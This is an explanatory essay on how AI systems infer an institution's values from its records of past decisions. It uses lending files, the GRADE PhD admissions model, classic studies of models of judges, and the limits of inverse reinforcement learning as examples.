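# Learning an Institution's Values from Its Past Decisions

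## What a decision record contains and why AI systems learn from it

Universities, lenders, courts and benefit offices answer the same kind of question thousands of times and keep files on past cases. These files form a decision record, which contains what the institution knew about each case and what it decided. The deciders are the people who made the decisions, such as loan officers, judges or admissions reviewers. Because the files show whom the institution accepted and whom it turned away, a computer system can infer a standard from them and apply it to the next case. Engineers now build AI systems that do this, either by training them on the files or by having them read past cases when a new one comes in. The hard part is knowing whether the institution would accept the resulting standard as its own.

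### What the files hold

Lending shows most clearly what a file contains, because the law specifies much of it. *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a regulation of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires a lender to keep the application, any other recorded information it used to evaluate the applicant, the notice of its decision and, if it refused, any statement of specific reasons it gave. The lender must keep these for 25 months after it notifies the applicant, or 12 months for most business credit.

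Mortgage lenders must also report their cases to the government, and the CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data* requires them to include applications that they denied or closed as incomplete, that the applicant withdrew, or that they approved but the applicant did not take up. These cases matter for learning because successful applications alone don't show where a standard lies. The CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* reports that about 4,768 institutions filed for 2025, and anyone can download their loan-by-loan entries in a form that protects privacy. The South Carolina Department of Consumer Affairs alone received information on 200,286 applications from that year, including the loan amount, the applicant's income, the action taken, the reason for any denial, and the applicant's race, ethnicity and gender.

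A file can hold facts that the lender may not use to judge applications. The retention rule lets a lender keep such facts, for instance where it collected them to monitor compliance with the law against credit discrimination, but restricts their use in judging applications. A builder who gives a model whole files also gives it those facts. Files can also be incomplete. A lender that decides mechanically, from items typed into a computer, may keep only those items and discard the rest of the application, so information the system ignored can be lost permanently.

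*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026), which describes a design for AI systems in firms, gives a much fuller list of eleven items that an entry should contain: the facts of the case, any recommendation a model made, the final decision, the action taken, the outcome, the reason for any override or exception, the supporting sources, the jurisdiction, the versions of the model and policy in force, the accountable reviewer, and the dates. The US retention rule does not list the officer who decided, the policy version or what happened to the loan, and each of these gaps causes problems when a machine learns from the files. Complete records are not enough on their own, however, and the paper warns that a memory of this kind "can itself become a source of bias".

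### Why builders turn to past decisions

Where an institution has clear written rules, programmers can turn them into software, as they have for many benefit agencies. Problems arise in cases that the rule writers did not foresee. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes one from a system that determined whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because that person was an amputee. Anyone reading the case with the system's purpose in mind would have seen that this answer did not indicate less need for care. Institutions give their officers discretion partly because nobody can list in advance everything that will matter.

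How officers use that discretion is hard to find in a manual. Programmers once tried to capture this kind of judgment by having experts explain their reasoning and then coding the explanations by hand. The resulting programs, called expert systems, failed partly because people cannot always explain how they reach a judgment. Developers later had people label examples with the right answer and trained a learning algorithm to predict the labels. In this sense, a decision record is a very large set of examples that the institution has already labeled in the course of its ordinary work.

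*Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), a proposal for a company-wide AI system, claims that the knowledge of how a firm's controllers decide what to approve is "overwhelmingly tacit", meaning that it rests on habit and judgment and is hardly documented at all. This claim helps justify the proposal's own design, but Weller and Barkett (2026), who compared language models with a court and a bank in *Whose Alignment?*, start from a similar premise, that much of what an organisation knows is hard to write down. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) makes a more modest claim. In its purchasing example, a written policy may send every deviation involving medical equipment to compliance review, whatever the sum, but other useful knowledge emerges only when experts repeatedly resolve the same mismatch in the same way. Such agreement is decent evidence of an unwritten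 rule, and if the experts keep disagreeing, there may not be one.

The volume of cases is another reason to have AI systems learn from past decisions. Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, received 57,622 first-year applications for about 7,000 places in autumn 2025. Each applicant writes four short essays, and two people used to score each essay. Gecker (2025) reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that even 200 readers struggled to keep up. An AI model that learned from past applicants' essays and the scoring guide has now replaced one of the two readers. The university expects to save at least 8,000 hours, which is about right, since reading some 230,000 essays once, at two minutes each, takes nearly that long. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the model only confirms a human reader's score, and people make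 all the admissions decisions. If the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, another person reads the essay. When both readers were human, the university allowed a gap of four points, which gives some idea of how much disagreement its past scores may contain.

Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Gecker that another attraction is consistency, since a model does not get tired or have a bad day. This benefit is real but limited. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* separates two complaints people make when they call a decision arbitrary, that the decider treats like cases differently and that the decider has no good reason for the criterion. A coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers may be perfectly consistent but still has no good reason for the choice. A model that copies past judgments can even out their inconsistencies,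 but its decisions will be only as well reasoned as those judgments.

### Three meanings of an institution's values

When someone proposes that an AI system should follow "the institution's values", they may mean the institution's stated policy, its practice, or the aims it would endorse on reflection. Stated policy is the rules and aims the institution has written down. Practice is how its decision-makers actually decided, whatever the rules said. The aims it would endorse on reflection are those its members would stand behind if they looked honestly at both the rules and the decisions and asked what they were for.

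These can differ even when officers follow the rules. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang's study of how US housing authorities rank people for housing assistance. The authorities' rules put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the programme's basic purpose. The authorities may have intended this, but they rarely made their reasons explicit while drawing up the rules, and those reasons are hard to recover afterwards. So even a faithful reading of the written rule doesn't tell us what the authority would say if pressed.

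A decision record is direct evidence only of practice. If an officer refused four in five applicants of some kind, the files show that this happened. Inferring stated policy from those refusals requires assuming that the officer followed the manual, and inferring the aims the institution would endorse requires assuming that the officer also chose well. Either assumption may be reasonable in an office that trains its staff and reviews their work, but it needs evidence from outside the pattern of approvals and refusals.

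*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a general form of this point against methods that infer people's values from their choices. It argues that people depart from their own goals in systematic ways, and that their preferences are built from reasons and values that their choices don't show. The paper proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed to. In lending, a credit assessor would follow a standard that both borrowers and the lender could accept, and past approvals would be at most one input to that standard.

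No office keeps a file of its considered aims, and a committee that tried to state them might produce something as vague as the manual. Past decisions are plentiful and machine-readable, which probably explains why they so often stand in for both the aims and the manual. Weller and Barkett ask whether a model should follow historical practice, stated ethical commitments or current regulatory standards. Regulations come from outside the institution and may not match its values, but a lender still has to obey them.

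### An invented lender with two officers

An invented example can put numbers on these differences. A lender has a record of 1,000 past applications, which it assigned at random to two officers, A and B, 500 each. Half of each officer's files are "long", meaning they contain much credit history, and half are "thin", meaning they contain little. (Thin files are a real problem for lenders. The CFPB distinguishes adults with no credit record from those whose record is too slight or too old to yield a credit score.) Both officers approve 80% of long files, but officer A approves 60% of thin files and officer B approves 20%.

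| | Long files approved | Thin files approved | All files approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 200 of 250 (80%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Officer B | 200 of 250 (80%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Both officers | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

If applicants had not been assigned at random, A might have received the better thin applicants. Random assignment should make the two groups of 250 alike apart from luck, which would typically produce a gap of about four percentage points between the officers. The actual gap is 40 points, so it must come almost entirely from the officers themselves.

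Suppose the lender's manual requires "sufficient credit history" but doesn't define it. Then A and B can both claim to be following stated policy. In practice, the lender handles thin files in two different ways. On reflection, it might endorse lending to anyone likely to repay, or it might care more about avoiding losses on people it knows little about. Nothing in the table favours either possibility.

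### Labels, outcomes and ways of learning

Training a model means giving it many past cases, each with an answer attached, called the label, and adjusting its internal numbers until its own answers come close to the labels. In the lender's record, the label would usually be the officer's decision to approve or refuse. An outcome is what happened after the decision, such as whether the borrower repaid. If A approved a thin file and the borrower defaulted, the case has the label "approve" and a bad outcome. A thin file that B refused has the label "refuse" but no outcome, because there was no loan to repay.

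Training a model on the officers' decisions teaches it what the officers would do, while training it on repayment teaches it which borrowers repay but little about how the lender judges. Training on outcomes still involves a value judgment, because someone has to choose the outcome. For example, a university that trains a model to predict applicants' later grades and admits those with the highest predictions has in effect decided that the purpose of admission is to select students who will get high grades.

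There are three main ways to learn an institution's own judgment from its record. Imitation means training a model to predict what the deciders would have decided, as Virginia Tech's essay reader does with scores. Inverse reinforcement learning and related methods in economics infer the goals that would explain the institution's behaviour. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) applies this approach to a Mexican anti-poverty programme, to estimate how far the programme favoured some households because they would benefit more and how far because it placed a higher value on helping them. The third way is to show past cases to a language model, a system that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text, when it handles a new case.

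Nevada has built a tool of this last kind for unemployment benefit appeals. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes how the software compares a hearing's transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision, which a human referee checks. The rollout took longer than planned because the tool was less accurate than officials wanted, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A past decision that guides or constrains a new one is called a precedent, whether a judge or a machine reads it.

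All of these methods depend on the files, which can be misleading in several ways. Officers A and B disagree about thin files, so a pooled model, which treats their decisions as if one person had made them, learns from two conflicting standards. The lender knows how its loans turned out but not how the applicants it refused would have done, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. An officer may have acted on an interview remark that was never recorded in the file. If earlier officers turned people away because of their ethnic origin, a model can continue the practice without data on ethnic origin by using a proxy such as surname. The lender's standard may also have changed since the officers made their decisions, either through a deliberate policy change or through policy drift, a change in practice that nobody decided on.

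## Training a model to repeat past decisions

The most direct way to learn from a decision record is to train a model to imitate the decisions, using them as labels. Nobody has to write down the standard, find out how the cases turned out, or infer the goals behind the decisions. One unusually well documented example is GRADE ("graduate admissions evaluator"), which the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used from 2013 to help choose its PhD students.

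*GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a system built to predict which applicants a department's admissions committee would accept, so that reviewers could concentrate on the doubtful ones. The department had more applications than its faculty could read. In the early 1990s it received about 200 a year, and at least two reviewers read each one and scored it from 0 to 5. By 2013 the number of applications had nearly tripled.

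### From a file to a score

Waters and Miikkulainen trained GRADE on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labeled only with whether the committee had admitted the applicant. Reviewers had also written comments explaining their scores, but those comments were not in the training data.

A model of this kind needs every file as a list of numbers. GRADE ranked each applicant's grades and test scores against those of other applicants and turned each rank into a series of yes-or-no entries. For example, an applicant whose grades were at the 42nd percentile got a "yes" for "at least 20", "at least 40", "below 60" and "below 80", and a "no" for the other four entries. This let the model learn that a good enough score mattered more than the very best one. For the recommendation letters, the software counted words and compressed the counts into 50 numbers. It could process applicants' statements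 of purpose the same way, but the designers dropped them because they did not improve the predictions. The designers also asked faculty members to sort universities into "elite", "good" and "other". The final list for each applicant had 427 numbers.

GRADE used logistic regression, a standard method for turning such a list into a probability:

p(admit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here x is the applicant's list of numbers and w is a list of weights, one for each number. To get w·x, the program multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A total of 0 gives a 50% chance of admission, a total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%.

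Training means finding the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))) + λ Σ |w|

The first sum runs over the past applicants, with y equal to +1 for those the committee admitted and −1 for those it rejected. It measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the decisions. If the committee admitted someone to whom the model gave a 90% chance, that case adds only 0.11, but if the model gave a 10% chance, it adds 2.3. The second sum is a penalty on the weights, and λ sets its size. Training sets a weight to zero unless the feature improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. Only 58 of the 427 dimensions have nonzero weights after training, which is a short enough list for a person to read. The penalty also makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the 1,467 files.

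Undergraduate grades, the quantitative score on the US graduate admissions test and the applicant's previous university strongly influenced the predicted chance of admission. Letters with words such as "best", "award" and "research" raised it, while "good", "class" and "programming" lowered it. Applying to work on machine learning also lowered it, because the department had many well-qualified applicants in that field. This last effect shows a difficulty with using decisions as labels. The committee's decisions depended partly on how many new students each research area wanted, so the model learned about the supply of places as well as the quality of applicants.

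GRADE presented its prediction as a score like those the reviewers gave. It ranked each applicant's predicted probability of admission among those of all past and present applicants, then converted the rank to a score of up to 5 based on the distribution of past human scores. The 78.8th percentile became 4.0 and the 96.8th became 4.5, with ranks in between converted proportionally. GRADE also showed reviewers the two strongest and two weakest parts of the file, which it found by replacing each part with other applicants' values and recording how much the prediction changed.

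In 2013 these scores determined how much attention each of the 588 applications had to receive.

| GRADE's score | Applications | Reviewer's first task |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Check the score |
| Above 3.83, up to 4.4 | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Check the score |

A full review took about 20 minutes and a check about a fifth of that. Reviewers who disagreed with the score they were checking had to do a full review and enter their own score. The committee then sent 103 applications, mostly borderline ones, to a second round and met to make the final decisions.

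The checks mattered because GRADE had no information about publications, awards, the standing of the letter writers, or the subject of the applicant's first degree. The designers could not reliably extract these automatically, so they told reviewers to look for them, as well as for unusual home institutions and letters the software could not read. An applicant with weak grades and an excellent publication therefore depended on a reviewer noticing the publication in about four minutes. Reviewers caught some of these cases. The largest disagreements were over files that GRADE scored between 1 and 2 and people scored between 2 and 4, and Waters and Miikkulainen suggest that missing information, such as publications, may be a reason.

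### How old refusals count against new applicants

The applicants in the training data came from 714 universities, too many for the model to learn a separate weight for each. GRADE instead gave each university a single number based on how often the committee had admitted its applicants. With only a few applicants from most places, the raw admission rate would jump around, so the designers combined it with a starting assumption, known as a prior. If the prior is Beta(α, β), the expected admission rate is

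(α + admitted) / (α + β + admitted + refused)

Take an illustrative prior of Beta(1, 9), which works as if the committee had already admitted one applicant from the university and refused nine. A university with no record then has an expected rate of 1/10, or 10%. Suppose the committee has refused all eight applicants from some university. Its expected rate falls to 1/18, about 5.6%. If the committee had admitted just one of the eight, the rate would be 2/18, about 11%. (GRADE used the expected logarithm of the odds rather than the percentage. In this example it falls from about −2.7 to −3.4 after the eight refusals.)

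Waters and Miikkulainen treat this number as an estimate of a university's reputation, and it was one of the most heavily weighted features in the model. The estimate is reasonable when the software has no other information about universities, but the eight applicants may have had poor grades, applied in a crowded research area, or met a reviewer who had never heard of the university. A ninth applicant still has a lower predicted chance, even with excellent grades, and their file is more likely to get only a check. If the committee refuses that applicant too and the department retrains the model, the expected rate drops again, to 1/19. In this way past refusals make new ones more likely, even if nobody on the committee holds anything against the university.

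### How closely GRADE matched the committee

The committee admitted 92 of the 588 applicants in 2013. GRADE predicted 87.1% of these decisions correctly, but a program that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time, a difference of about 16 applicants. GRADE did much better at the extremes, where the committee relied on it most. It could pick out about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes, and about a tenth of the admitted ones with none. The committee's decisions on applicants between these extremes were hard to predict.

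GRADE's score was within 0.2 points of the human score on 40% of files, while two human reviewers' scores were that close 50.3% of the time. The 40% presumably excludes files that reviewers only checked, since 62% of files needed only a successful check, which the paper counts as full agreement.

The department saved time, but how much depends on the assumptions. Reviewers needed 362 full reviews in 2013, or 0.62 per applicant, compared with 2.06 in 2011, a fall of about 70%. The fall is 58% if we include another 150 reviews by committee members who ignored the instructions. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the work took 145 hours instead of 549, a saving of 74%, but this assumes that GRADE also cut the time for each full review by about a quarter. Without that assumption, the saving is closer to 65%.

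A more serious problem with the agreement figures is that reviewers in 2013 could see GRADE's scores before giving their own, so some of the agreement may have come from reviewers following them. In a trial the year before, reviewers did not see the scores. That trial was better suited to testing the predictions, but the paper reports only that it reduced the number of reviews by 24%.

### Why the department withdrew it

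GRADE attracted little public notice until late 2020, when its designers were due to give a talk to the University of Maryland's physics department. Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, criticised the system on Twitter the day before. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports that the Texas department announced during the talk that it no longer used GRADE, citing the "potential to encode bias" in such systems. The university's graduate school later gave a different but compatible reason. It told Texas Standard, a public radio programme, that the department had stopped using GRADE in early 2020 because changes in the data and software had made it hard to maintain.

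Inside Higher Ed reported in December 2020 that Musthafa objected to GRADE because departments ask for letters and personal statements partly to give people with weaker grades or fewer advantages another chance to be heard, and GRADE removed that chance. Steve Rolston, who chaired the Maryland physics department, argued that the model had built in whatever bias the committee had in 2013. He also doubted that human review offered much protection, because reviewers read a file differently when they know an algorithm has rated the applicant poorly. Reviewers also spent less time on applicants with low GRADE scores, which strengthens this worry. Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias, was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited how scores differed between demographic groups.

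The designers replied that they had built GRADE to reproduce the committee's decisions, not to improve on them, and that a faculty member had looked at every file. They also said that when they gave the model each applicant's gender and ethnic origin in an experiment, training assigned both a weight of zero. Miikkulainen told The Register that this meant reviewers had not used either one.

That conclusion is too strong. The penalty removes any feature that adds too little to the others, including one whose information they already carry. Graduate-school grades also got a weight of zero, and reviewers probably didn't ignore those. Critics made a related point about proxies, such as the name of a women's college, which can reveal an applicant's gender. Decades earlier, a program at St George's, a London medical school, had reproduced discriminatory admissions decisions. None of this shows that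 the Texas committee discriminated, but the zero weights are only weak evidence that it didn't. The audit that Raghavan had in mind would have been more informative.

### Why a model can outperform the person it copies

Psychologists found around 1970 that a model trained only to copy a person's decisions can do better than that person. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had used eleven scores from a personality questionnaire to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. Each patient also had a hospital diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then compared both the ratings and the model with the diagnoses.

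The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical model's correlation was 0.31, and 86% of the models did better than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons, so their advantage did not come only from being tested on the same cases used to build them.

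Goldberg's explanation is that people do not apply their own standards consistently. They get tired, bored or distracted, and may judge the same file differently on another day. Fitting a model to many judgments averages out these fluctuations and leaves the weight the person usually gives each piece of information. The model then applies the same weights every time.

A model of a judge is more accurate than the judge only when it gains more from removing the judge's inconsistency than it loses by missing the judge's insight. With the best possible weights, the eleven scores would have a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnoses. Predictions from a typical psychologist's implied weights had a correlation of 0.68 with those from the best weights, so the model's accuracy was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's own ratings had a correlation of only 0.77 with the model's predictions, which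 lowers 0.31 to about 0.24. But psychologists also noticed some useful patterns that a weighted sum misses, and these added back about 0.05, giving a total close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured for the psychologists themselves.

Robyn Dawes found the same effect in admissions to the University of Oregon's psychology PhD programme. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he reports that the committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings faculty gave the same students a few years later. A model of the committee had a correlation of 0.25. This is thin evidence on its own, because only 23 students could be used to compare the committee with later results, according to a footnote in Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). With so few students, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.2.

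*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks and found an average accuracy of 0.55 for people and an estimated 0.64 for models of them. A lending study that Dawes describes is a disputed exception. In it, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of them 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some lopsided financial ratios and found that 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on.

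Dawes first thought such models worked because they extracted a judge's sound principles from inconsistent behaviour. By 1972 he had changed his mind, after an assistant built 10,000 models with random weights for each task. The only constraint was that each weight had the right sign, so better grades, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favour. The table gives the average correlation with the outcome in four studies.

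| What people had to predict | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own or better, and equal weights did better still. Much of the benefit seems to come from choosing sensible information and adding it up consistently, rather than from the judges' particular weights. This makes accurate prediction easier, but it makes an institution's values harder to learn, because very different weights can produce similar rankings. For example, if two unrelated qualities matter, scores that count the first twice as heavily as the second have a correlation of 0.80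 with scores that do the reverse. A model can therefore match past decisions fairly well and still get the institution's priorities backwards.

A model of a judge also cannot remove an error that the judge makes every time. Dawes's original explanation required that the judge's departures from good principles not be systematically related to the information in the file. Goldberg cites a similar warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. Goldberg's data fit this account. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings had already removed most of their random error, and a model of that average did slightly worse than the average itself, at 0.33 against 0.35.

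### What agreement with past decisions measures

Goldberg and Dawes could tell that a model was better than a judge only because they had something other than the judge's opinion to compare it with. Builders of imitation systems usually test them on past decisions kept out of the training data, and count how often the model agrees. Waters and Miikkulainen likewise compared GRADE with the committee, not with how well students did in the PhD programme. Agreement measures fidelity, meaning how closely the model reproduces what the deciders did. It is the right measure if the aim is to save reviewers' time without changing the results, which was GRADE's stated purpose. But any disagreement with the record counts as the model's mistake, even if the decider judged poorly that day.

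Officer B at the invented lender approved 80% of long credit files and 20% of thin ones. A simple model of B would approve every long file and refuse every thin one, agreeing with B on 200 of the 250 files in each group, or 80% overall. Dropping B's exceptions removes some noise if they were due to mood, but loses some good judgment if B had noticed something important in those files. The model's agreement with B would be 80% whether all or none of the thin-file applicants B refused would have repaid their loans.

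## Inferring the goals behind the decisions

A model that copies past decisions offers little guidance when circumstances change. Suppose the invented lender starts asking borrowers for collateral. A default then costs it less, so it can probably accept riskier borrowers, but its old approvals don't show how much riskier. Someone who knew how the officers weighed a default against a lost customer could work it out. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for estimating such goals from past decisions.

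Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise a given reward, a number that measures how well the program is doing. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists had been developing very similar methods since the late 1980s, building on models of one-off choices from the 1970s. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

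A trip involves a series of choices, each of which affects the next. A loan application needs only one yes-or-no decision, which makes the mathematics much simpler.

### From choices to values

The standard assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always. For an officer who can approve or refuse applicant x, it takes this form:

P(approve | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βu(x)))

Here u(x) is how much better approving the applicant is than refusing, judged by the officer's own goals. It is negative if refusing is better. The number β measures how consistently the officer picks the better option. If β is 0, the officer is equally likely to approve or refuse. If β is very large, the officer almost always picks the better option, even when the difference is small.

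This is the formula GRADE used for PhD applicants, with βu(x) in place of the weighted total w·x, and it is fitted in the same way. The interpretation differs, because GRADE's designers used the total only to predict the committee's decisions, while an analyst using inverse reinforcement learning treats it as a measure of what the deciders wanted.

Officer B approved 20% of thin files, which gives βu = ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. Officer A approved 60%, which gives about 0.41. The record determines only the product of β and u. Officer B may dislike thin files mildly and act on that consistently (u = −0.7, β = 2), or dislike them strongly and act erratically (u = −2.8, β = 0.5). *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that assuming the wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. Rescaling is harmless for a single officer, since the applicants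 stay in the same order, but it makes the strength of two officers' preferences hard to compare.

Researchers also disagree about where the randomness comes from. Machine learning researchers usually treat it as part of how the person chooses. Economists more often assume the person always picks the best option but knows things the analyst doesn't. Rawat and Rust show that both assumptions lead to the same choice probabilities, so the analyst cannot use the formula to tell whether officer B's exceptions for thin files were whims or good judgment.

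Preference learning applies the same idea to comparisons. Suppose the lender shows an officer two applications and asks which one to fund. The Bradley–Terry model gives each application a score r and assumes that

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as the economists' standard model of a choice between two options. AI developers use it to train language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and it would suit an admissions committee or grant panel that ranks applicants. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), the usual way of fitting the model recovers the true scores if people's choices follow it. That is a substantial condition, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that any method of this kind has a model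 of the human decider built in.

A good fit doesn't show that this model of the decider is right. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial solution that always fits perfectly, setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For officer B and thin files, approving would be worth ln 0.2 and refusing ln 0.8. The difference is −1.39, as before, so the analyst has only rewritten B's practice in other units. To learn more, the analyst has to say in advance what the officers might care about.

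### What a lender's cut-off implies

Suppose the officers care about money. A repaid loan gains the lender g, a default loses it l, and a refusal gains or loses nothing. If an applicant will repay with probability p, the expected gain from approving is pg − (1 − p)l. This is at least zero when

p ≥ l / (l + g)

If the lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, it should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 400/500, or 0.8. An analyst can also work backwards from a cut-off of c to the ratio of loss to gain, l/g = c/(1 − c), so an officer with a cut-off of 0.8 weighs a default four times as heavily as a repaid loan.

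Now suppose the record shows that an officer approves applicants only if their true chance of repaying is at least 0.9. If the officer forecasts repayment accurately, then the officer weighs defaults nine to one. But an officer who weighs defaults four to one, as the lender does, would also refuse the same applicants if they were too pessimistic and took a true 0.9 for 0.8.

The pessimism only has to follow a regular pattern. For example, the officer might see every applicant's odds of repaying as 2.25 times worse than they are, so that odds of nine to one look like four to one. An applicant with a true chance of 0.85 then seems to have a chance of about 0.72, and the officer refuses. An applicant with a true chance of 0.95 seems to have about 0.89, and the officer approves. If k is the factor by which the officer misjudges the odds, the rule is to approve when

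p / (1 − p) ≥ k × l/g

The analyst can learn from the record only that the right-hand side equals 9. It could be 1 × 9 or 2.25 × 4, and the analyst could not tell which, however many more decisions of this kind were recorded. In simulations, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) likewise found that more comparisons reduced the statistical error in the inferred reward but did not remove the effect of a fixed mistake about beliefs.

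The lender would care about the difference if it gave the officer's inferred values to a system with accurate forecasts. With a weight of nine, the system would refuse an applicant who has a 0.85 chance of repaying. With a weight of four, it would approve the loan, and the lender would expect to make $25 on it.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who learn from experience. Suppose a loan officer mistakes one repaid loan in nine for a default. If borrowers repay 90% of the time, the officer will come to believe that they repay only 80% of the time. In the paper's model, this officer behaves exactly like an unbiased officer in a world where the rate really is 80%, so an observer who sees only the officer's actions can do no better than guess whether the officer is biased. An observer who can intervene may do better, by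 repeatedly making a person's favourite option fail and watching whether they give it up. This test exposes people who explain away bad news, but not this officer, who already notices every default. It also can't be run on files that are already closed.

Researchers sometimes combine values and beliefs deliberately. In a study of bail decisions, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) use "racial bias" to cover both preferences and inaccurate stereotypes. That makes sense for measuring how judges treat people, but someone who wants to know what the court values has to separate the two.

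A quota can also raise the cut-off without any change in values. Suppose 600 of the lender's 1,000 applicants have at least a 0.8 chance of repaying, and 400 of those have at least a 0.9 chance. The lender has enough money for 600 loans, so it approves all 600. The next year, the applicants have the same chances of repaying, but the lender has money for only 400 loans. It approves the best 400, and its cut-off rises to 0.9. An analyst who didn't know about the budget would conclude that the lender now weighs a default nine times as heavily as a repaid loan, when the weight is still four.

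To correct for this, the analyst can include λ, the expected gain the lender gives up by not lending the same money to another applicant. The lender then approves a loan when pg − (1 − p)l ≥ λ, so the cut-off for p is (l + λ)/(l + g). With g = 1 and l = 4, a cut-off of 0.9 means that λ = 0.5, half the gain from a repaid loan.

| Reason for a cut-off of 0.9 | Weight on a default | A true 0.9 looks like | Cut-off with accurate forecasts and ample money |
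|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pessimism | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shortage of money | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

GRADE's training data had the same problem, since the committee turned down good applicants in machine learning partly because so many applied. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about which options a person had can lead to disastrously wrong conclusions about their goals. Still, a quota is easier to deal with than a false belief, because the lender knows how much money it had each year. If it keeps that figure with the files, an analyst can check whether the cut-off moved with the budget.

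### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't work for inferring goals. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward, meaning what the person wants, and p is the planner, meaning everything that turns those wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. (This p is not the chance of repayment.) The person's full pattern of behaviour is the policy, π, and a pair explains it if p(R) = π.

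They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal, even if the analyst knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data on behaviour cannot help.

Three pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, show how badly the inference can go. Each of them would explain the officer who refuses everyone below 0.9:

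- The officer wants nothing and simply follows this rule, whatever the consequences.
- The officer is perfectly rational, and the only goal is to make exactly these decisions.
- The officer wants to make any decisions but these, and gets it wrong every time.

A machine that tried to serve the officer would act completely differently depending on which pair it accepted. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward it can't rule out on which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

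They measure an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to its reward takes only a short instruction, so no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair can be built from the policy with a similarly short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for doing what π does", so these pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost nothing to the program, so a sensible account of someone's goals is hardly any simpler than its exact opposite.

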